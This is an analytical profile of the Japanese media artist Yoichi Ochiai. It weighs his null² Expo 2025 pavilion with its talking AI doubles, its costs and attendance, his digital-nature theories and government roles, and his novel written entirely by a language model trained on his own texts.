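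In "Installation Mode", visitors stayed outside the theatre's mirrored room and looked in. In "Dialogue Mode", they went inside for a story about human history, from fire and religion to AI, and then watched from outside as well. Both groups then came to a timeline of technology on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step covers a tenth as much time as the one before, and to a tea room with a golden robot arm. The arm refers to the golden tea room of the sixteenth-century ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi.

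### A double that talks

The story in Dialogue Mode needed copies of the visitors. According to Ochiai's case study, visitors scanned themselves with a phone beforehand, although in some accounts the theatre scanned them as they stood in it.

They used an app called Scaniverse, which relies on Gaussian splatting. This technique stores a body as a cloud of soft-edged coloured blobs, each with its own position, size and transparency. To show the body from a new angle, the computer projects the blobs onto the screen and blends them, which is fast enough to do live.

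A second app, Mirrored Body, made this figure talk. It cloned the visitor's voice from a recording and built a profile of their interests and manner from conversations. A large language model used the profile to write the double's replies, and the software moved the face and lips to match. People could talk to their double at home, or to other people's. In the theatre, the visitor's phone passed the data to the pavilion's system.

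A blob cloud is stiff, so an animated double also needs a way to bend. Animators attach a surface to a movable skeleton, which they call "skinning". In November 2025, the University of Tsukuba released code for the avatar technology under the name "Instant Skinned Gaussian Avatars", according to headlines collected by the Digital Nature Group.

For each session, the system picked three visitors at random and showed their doubles on the monolith. Most people in the theatre had prepared in the same way but saw only other people's doubles, which weakens Ochiai's description of the pavilion as a uniquely personal experience.

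Two other claims in his case study need caution. Ochiai writes that blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed, prevents misuse of the avatars' data, but it cannot stop someone from misusing a voice they have already copied. He also writes that talking to the double deepens people's understanding of themselves. This may be true of some people, but he acknowledges that the study has no data on how visitors responded.

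### What it cost and who got in

In *万博パビリオン建設契約の状況* (2023), Masayuki Sawada, an engineer who advises on public construction, compared the building contracts for the theme pavilions. The Expo's organisers first offered up to ¥630 million for null², the lowest ceiling of the six pavilions they put out to tender, and nobody bid. After they changed the design and raised the ceiling, they received one bid, at ¥1.18 billion. This was 87% above the first ceiling, the largest rise of the six. Sawada complained that all six pavilions ended up with a single bidder, so competition did nothing to hold prices down. Some of the increase for null² may have paid for the design changes.

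The organisers' construction budget covered up to ¥700 million per theme pavilion, a third of it from the national government. At least ¥480 million for null² therefore had to come from outside that budget. The contract was for detailed design and construction, so the exhibition's robots, screens and software presumably cost extra.

About 600,000 people visited null², according to *Yoichi Ochiai Announces Next Chapter for null²* (2026), a travel site's report on his later plans. That is about 3,260 a day, which is plausible for a building this small, so the figure very probably counts people who went inside. About 170,000 used the Mirrored Body app. Some sources give a figure of ten million, which is for people said to have come to the area around the pavilion. This can only be an estimate, because nobody needed a ticket to look at the outside. It is also high, at more than a third of all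 admissions to the Expo.

The commonly quoted odds of getting a place at null² are roughly 30 to 1, which is plausible given the Expo's attendance. The Expo had 25.6 million admissions, excluding staff and other pass holders, according to the organisers' review, *２０２５年日本国際博覧会（大阪・関西万博）を終えて* (2026). That is about 43 for every visitor to null². The two ratios measure different things, because many people came to the Expo several times and not everyone wanted to see null².

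### Reception, and Ochiai's own account

Casa BRUTUS ranked the pavilion first at the Expo for architecture and design. The building also won the Minna no Kenchiku ("everyone's architecture") Grand Prize for 2026 and a silver prize at the Japan Space Design Awards. These honours are good evidence of the quality of the design, especially the façade, which everyone could see, but weaker evidence of the quality of the conversations with the doubles, which relatively few people experienced.

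The obvious complaint about null² was that so few people could get in. On the closing night, the crowd around the pavilion was so dense that people could not move. Casa BRUTUS returned to the subject the following year in *落合陽一〈null²〉が横浜に転生。予約できなかったあの万博パビリオンが常設ミュージアムシアターに！* (2026), describing null² in the headline as the pavilion people had been unable to book.

Ochiai and his team held a funeral for the pavilion that day. In *万博を終えて*, an essay dated 22 December 2025, he wrote that null² had been heading for "goodbye" since its birth, and that the ceremony was a way to thank something that would never return in the same form. Watching visitors talk to their doubles day after day had felt to him like seeing his life flash before his eyes.

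Ochiai also argues in the essay that civilisation is at a turning point comparable to the coming of farming or industry, and that a world of digital nature necessarily brings Buddhist emptiness with it, so the idea was not just his personal preference. He supports this with analogies, such as comparing computer networks to the Buddhist picture of a world in which every thing contains every other. The comparison is suggestive, but an analogy cannot establish necessity, and another artist could have built a mirrored pavilion full of AI on quite different ideas.

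### After Osaka

After the Expo, Ochiai's team ran a crowdfunding campaign to move the pavilion. It passed ¥100 million within 23 hours and ended with more than ¥281.5 million from 15,821 backers. Workers dismantled the pavilion rather than moving it intact. The organisers say the robots of the "sacred body" went to the manufacturer Fanuc and those from the façade went to two other companies. They also say Ochiai's association, Digital Nature and Arts, is to redesign and rebuild the pavilion for a horticultural expo in Yokohama.

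The successor to the inside of null² is null²ⁿ ("Nuru Nuru Nexus"), a permanent theatre on the fifth floor of the Landmark Plaza shopping centre at Yokohama Landmark Tower. Yoshioka (2026), in *万博閉幕から1年、落合陽一プロデュース「null²ⁿ」が10月14日開業へ*, gave the opening date as 14 October 2026, a year and a day after the Expo closed, and described five areas, two of them LED theatres. It very probably opened as planned, since the Casa BRUTUS article from November 2026 describes null² as already reborn in Yokohama. The plan was for people who made a double for Osaka to be able to meet it again there. The theatre also gives people who never got a place at the Expo another chance to see a version of the show.

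The pavilion's exterior is to return as null⁴ ("Tetra Nuru") at the International Horticultural Expo in Yokohama, from 19 March to 26 September 2027. Ochiai calls it a "reincarnation" of null², not a relocation. Rotating mirrors, set around a large object like a Buddhist prayer wheel, will reflect the flowers, the sky and the visitors. The work's four structures stand for the tetralemma, a scheme from Indian logic in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither.

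## Books, broadcasting, government advice and views on AI

Ochiai was famous in Japan years before the Expo, mainly because of television. His nickname, "the modern wizard" (現代の魔法使い), was in use by February 2017. That month the men's magazine *Weekly Playboy* printed the last of a short series of guest lectures from Tsukuba. Ochiai, normally the host, talked about his own career. In its introduction to the lecture, *落合陽一はいかにして“魔法使い”になったのか？* (2017), the magazine wrote that variety shows had made him widely known, partly for his extreme love of gummy sweets. Few people knew about his research or his idea of digital nature, which were hard to fit into a television slot.

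The lectures became a yearly feature. They came from a course on the content industries for first- and second-year students, in which Ochiai talked with a different guest each time. The magazine printed edited versions. *Weekly Playboy* reported that the second season ended in February 2018 before a standing-room crowd, with the adult-film actress and novelist Mana Sakura as the guest. A year later the guest was Shun Otokita, a Tokyo assembly member who had founded a political party with crowdfunded money.

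Ochiai's portfolio lists ten programmes up to 2022, including a comedy show in which celebrities admit their faults, the all-night political debate *Asa made Nama TV!* and Nippon TV's evening news. Two carry his name. *Weekly Ochiai*, a live discussion programme on the business news service NewsPicks, started in 2017 and has passed 300 episodes. The public broadcaster NHK began *Zoom Back × Ochiai* in 2020. Its premise, given in the subtitle of the 2022 book of the series, is to think about the future by taking a very wide view of the past.

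In 2025 the education ministry gave him its science and technology prize in the category for promoting public understanding.

### Updating institutions

Many of Ochiai's books are practical guides to work, education or Japan's future. The best known is probably *Japan Revival Strategy* (日本再興戦略), which came out on 31 January 2018, according to the Digital Nature Group. *Weekly Playboy* called it a bestseller in *落合陽一×箕輪厚介（幻冬舎）【前編】* (2018), a conversation between Ochiai and the book's editor, Kosuke Minowa. Minowa's series of business books by several authors sold more than a million copies in total in its first year.

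Ochiai told Minowa that he wanted to update institutions, not overthrow them. His example was the research contract between Pixie Dust Technologies and the University of Tsukuba. Japan has many national universities, so an arrangement that works at one can spread to the others, while a change that depends on one person's talent does not. He also worried about weaker universities, arguing that a university has less reason to keep students to itself if they can take Stanford lectures online and choose a mentor anywhere.

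Under the contract, Ochiai gave up the security of a state university salary in December 2017, and his company paid him instead. In *Japan Revival Strategy*, he describes this as a first for a Japanese national university. He says the scheme also let his laboratory pay its students, who in Japan often work unpaid on joint research. Yasuo Tanabe quotes the passage in *ＡＩ、ＩｏＴ時代の雇用大ミスマッチにどう対応するか* (2019), a paper in a college journal on information education.

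Paying students is a good reason for the scheme, but the scheme is harder to copy than he suggested, because few academics run a company with enough investors' money to pay their salaries.

### Government panels

Ochiai told Minowa that by late 2018 he was often discussing ideas over meals with ministers, mayors and the heads of listed companies. He was also joining government panels. The starting years below come from the Yoichi Ochiai Official Portfolio, whose list stops at 2022.

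| From | Body or role | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Cabinet Office expert panel on intellectual property | A long-term vision for patents, copyright and similar rights |
| 2019 | Cabinet Office "Visionary Council" for the Moonshot programme | Goals for ambitious, long-term research |
| 2019 | Working group of the health and economy ministries | Future innovation in health and care |
| 2019 | Cabinet Office round table | Scenarios for Japan's future |
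| 2020 | Working group on the digital reform bills | Laws that set up the Digital Agency |
| 2020 | Environment ministry study group | Climate and nature after the pandemic |
| 2020 | Cultural envoy, Agency for Cultural Affairs | Presenting Japanese culture abroad |
| 2020 | Theme producer, Expo 2025 | The null² pavilion |
| 2021 | Cabinet Secretariat council on social security | Support for all generations |
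| 2021 | Subcommittee of the economy ministry's Industrial Structure Council | New directions in economic and industrial policy |
| 2021 | "Digital Day" committee | A national day to promote digital technology |
| 2022 | Subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs | Cultural policy |

According to the portfolio's biography, the intellectual property post dates to 2018. Ochiai also became an "ambassador" for the Moonshot programme in 2021. His World Economic Forum profile still lists him as a government adviser on intellectual property, digital reform and Moonshot, but at least one of those jobs is over, since the digital reform bills became law in 2021.

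The range of subjects is striking for a specialist in sound waves and displays. It suggests that officials wanted a well-known young technologist as much as they wanted his technical expertise. A seat on a panel is also weak evidence of influence, because these bodies have many members and the ministries usually draft the conclusions. For the Expo, by contrast, he had to produce a building that people could judge.

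### From magic to digital nature

The label "wizard" fits the theory in Ochiai's first major book, *The Age of Magic* (魔法の世紀, 2015). He called the twentieth century an age of images, which mass media spread, and the present century an age of magic, in which computers are everywhere and people cannot see how they work. Magic in this sense means using something for its results without understanding the cause, as early humans used fire. In his essay *万博を終えて*, Ochiai applied the idea to smartphones and large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

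The comparison fits large language models better than phones. Most users do not know how a phone works, but the engineers who designed it do. Even the developers of a large language model cannot fully explain why it gave one answer rather than another.

The last chapter of *The Age of Magic* introduced "digital nature", a name Ochiai had come up with for his new laboratory. He developed the idea in *ユビキタスからディジタルネイチャーへ* (2017), a column for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan. The column starts from ubiquitous computing, computer scientist Mark Weiser's idea that computers will spread into everything around us. Weiser hoped for "calm technology" that would stay in the background until people needed it.

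Ochiai argued that improvements in virtual reality, connected devices and AI would bring about digital nature, and that people would stop being able to tell a conversation with a program from one with a person. Data could then appear as an object at one moment and as an image at another, which he compared to a phase transition, like ice turning to water. He concluded that design should move from putting humans at the centre to treating humans and machines as a hybrid. His examples included wood and metal that let light through, and systems that steer a person's body.

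The prediction about conversation has held up well, since people often cannot tell a chatbot's writing from a person's. The prediction about objects has come true far less, and a bead floating on ultrasound is impressive because it does not look like an ordinary object.

In his 2025 interview with the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research, Ochiai argued that people already live in digital nature. He cited research finding that the mass of human-made things overtook the mass of living things around 2020, and added that most artificial objects now contain computers. The finding about mass has good support, but it does not show that most artificial objects contain computers. Most human-made mass is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt, almost none of which contains a computer.

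A better argument in the same interview is about rice fields. People think of the countryside as rich in nature even though farmers made it, so a later generation could come to see a landscape full of computers the same way. The example shows that people's idea of nature can change, but not that it will come to include computers.

### Basic income or venture capital

*Digital Nature* (2018), which the Digital Nature Group dates to 15 June, develops the idea into a theory of society. Its subtitle refers to "wabi and sabi", the Japanese taste for plain and weathered things, in an ecosystem of computers. In the passages Tanabe quotes, Ochiai mainly argues that computers can bring back the variety of life before the modern age while keeping modern efficiency.

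He explains this by comparing people to fruit. In his account, modern schools shaped people into identical blocks because blocks are easy to stack, and factories needed workers who kept the same hours and habits. He sees the essence of AI as a computer's ability to model each person's differences, so that apples and bananas can be stacked as they are.

He then expects society to divide into two ways of life:

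- In "AI plus basic income", technology raises production so much that many societies share out the gains, through a regular payment to everyone or something close to it. People do short, simple work under the direction of machines.
- In "AI plus venture capital", people who want to go beyond the existing system use AI to do more with fewer workers and to create the next innovation. Their inventions keep the whole economy moving.

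Tanabe liked the book and thought it worth the effort despite some hard passages, but objected that this division is too simple. He doubted that it adequately addressed inequality or the needs of old people, and wanted a more detailed analysis.

His objection can be extended, because higher production does not lead to a basic income by itself. Somebody has to tax the gains and pay them out, and the people who own the machines may resist. Ochiai's scheme also depends on how easily a person can move from one way of life to the other. The division is a choice between a quiet life and a risky one only if moving is easy. Otherwise, it is a class system in which a minority invents things and everyone else follows instructions from software.

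Ochiai did address ageing a few months after the book came out, though not in reply to Tanabe. In *落合陽一×乙武洋匡「寛容な民主主義か、合理的な管理主義か？」* (2019), a conversation with the writer Hirotada Ototake, who was born without arms or legs, he pointed out that an ageing society will have far more wheelchair users. Disability acquired in later life will no longer be a minority concern, and technology made for this larger group could help people born disabled. This is a sensible answer on equipment and access, but it doesn't address who gets the money.

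In *Digital Nature*, Ochiai also argued that modern ideas are confined to words, and that neural networks offer a way past this limit because they can turn an image directly into a sound without describing either. Since then, the most influential AI systems have instead been language models, which learn from text.

### What he has said about the dangers

In *Digital Nature*, Ochiai wrote that talk of an "AI threat" misses what is happening. He argued that existing experts lose their jobs to AI engineers rather than to AI itself, because computer scientists are moving into every field. Tanabe agreed, and concluded that employers should prepare to take such people in. Ochiai advised workers to keep several specialities going at once, because any one skill can quickly lose its market value.

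His position in 2025 is hard to reconcile with this. He told the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research that society is moving away from people and machines making things together, and that machines with AI will carry out designs on their own while people choose among the results. That change would put engineers' jobs at risk along with everyone else's.

Ochiai told Ototake he feared that some Japanese would react against a society where everyone does as they like, and elect a populist who points to one social problem after another and then governs by making people uniform. He thought China might be heading that way by using information technology to score its citizens. Ototake replied that some people would gladly give up democracy for safer streets and a stronger economy. Ochiai thought it would be better to have computers do the extra work of accommodating people's differences, so that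 nobody resents it.

Ochiai's fruit comparison hides a problem. A system needs detailed information about each person to adapt a school or a job to them, and a government could use the same information to score them. Which of these happens depends on who holds the data and what the law lets them do with it, and better technology cannot settle that. Neither the 2017 column nor the essay after the Expo discusses such rules.

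### Hunters in a digital forest

Ochiai's 2026 book *Matagi Drive* (マタギドライヴ) is subtitled, roughly, "a theory of civilisation beyond human intelligence, at the edges of digital nature". The Matagi are traditional hunters in the mountains of northern Japan. Ochiai set out the comparison with the Matagi in *万博を終えて*. They belong to a farming society, but when they hunt in the winter mountains they use their own vocabulary, follow their own beliefs and become part of the forest.

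Ochiai sees something similar in how people now make culture with computers. The lines between author and reader, or composer and DJ, are fading, and tools appear and vanish quickly. A person can hunt for something good among what machines and other people have already produced, instead of planning and cultivating a work as a farmer would. Ochiai calls this culture "digital fermentation" or "techno folk craft". He expects it to bring art, scholarship and daily life back together, and wants universities to help people enjoy it.

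The image fits the experience of searching through hundreds of AI-generated pictures for the right one, but it describes a civilisation less well. Companies own AI models and can change them or charge for access whenever they like, whereas no company controls the winter mountains in that way. Matagi also survive by knowing the forest extremely well, while the people in *The Age of Magic* use things they do not understand.

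### A novel he did not type

Ochiai applied some of these ideas to his own work with his first commercially published novel, *すべては計算でできている* ("Everything Is Made of Computation"), which came out on 18 September 2026. In it, a 29-year-old systems engineer talks with an AI about unfairness at work, jealousy, marriage, his parents and death. The book treats people as computing devices with a brain and a body. Ochiai told the culture site Real Sound, in *1文字も書いていない？* (2026), that a language model wrote every character of it.

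Ochiai began with a harness (the tools, rules and software around a model) and a loop that set the order in which the model drafted and revised. The prose was flat and had little literary novelty. This mattered to him because he thinks a novel, like music or poetry, can keep a reader engaged through the feel of its words even where they mean little. So from February 2026 he also trained the model on his own language. The model suddenly improved around July, and he rebuilt the harness to suit it.

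The training data came to about 350 million characters, which he compared to 4,000 paperbacks. Everything he had written made up about 300 million, including about 20 million from posts on X and 25 million from the blogging platform note. Transcripts of interviews and conversations added about 30 million. The hardest material to collect was personal: files from the Mac he used at university, old social-media diaries, emails and chat logs.

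These figures are probably too high for one person's writing. 300 million characters over twenty years is about 41,000 a day, or nearly half a paperback by his own conversion. Emails and chat logs usually contain other people's messages and repeated text, which may explain much of the total.

Ochiai blames the early failures on the data. With only a small amount, the model had no individuality. Training it on his published books alone produced something like a parody of him, and adding his roughly 250 research papers did not help because papers follow a set form. He said the writing improved sharply once he added private messages and speech. That explanation is plausible, since people are less guarded in a chat than in a book. But he changed the amount of data, the kind of data and the training over the same months, so it is unclear from his account which change improved the writing. He also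 judged for himself whether the result sounded like him.

Ochiai made it a rule never to change the text by hand or tell the AI to fix a particular passage because, he said, a human correction would make the title untrue. AI also made the revisions after the first draft and produced the afterword and cover. He could still change the model, its data or the harness, and he decided when the writing was good enough. He was therefore working as the engineer who takes the expert's job in *Digital Nature*, rather than as a writer in the usual sense.
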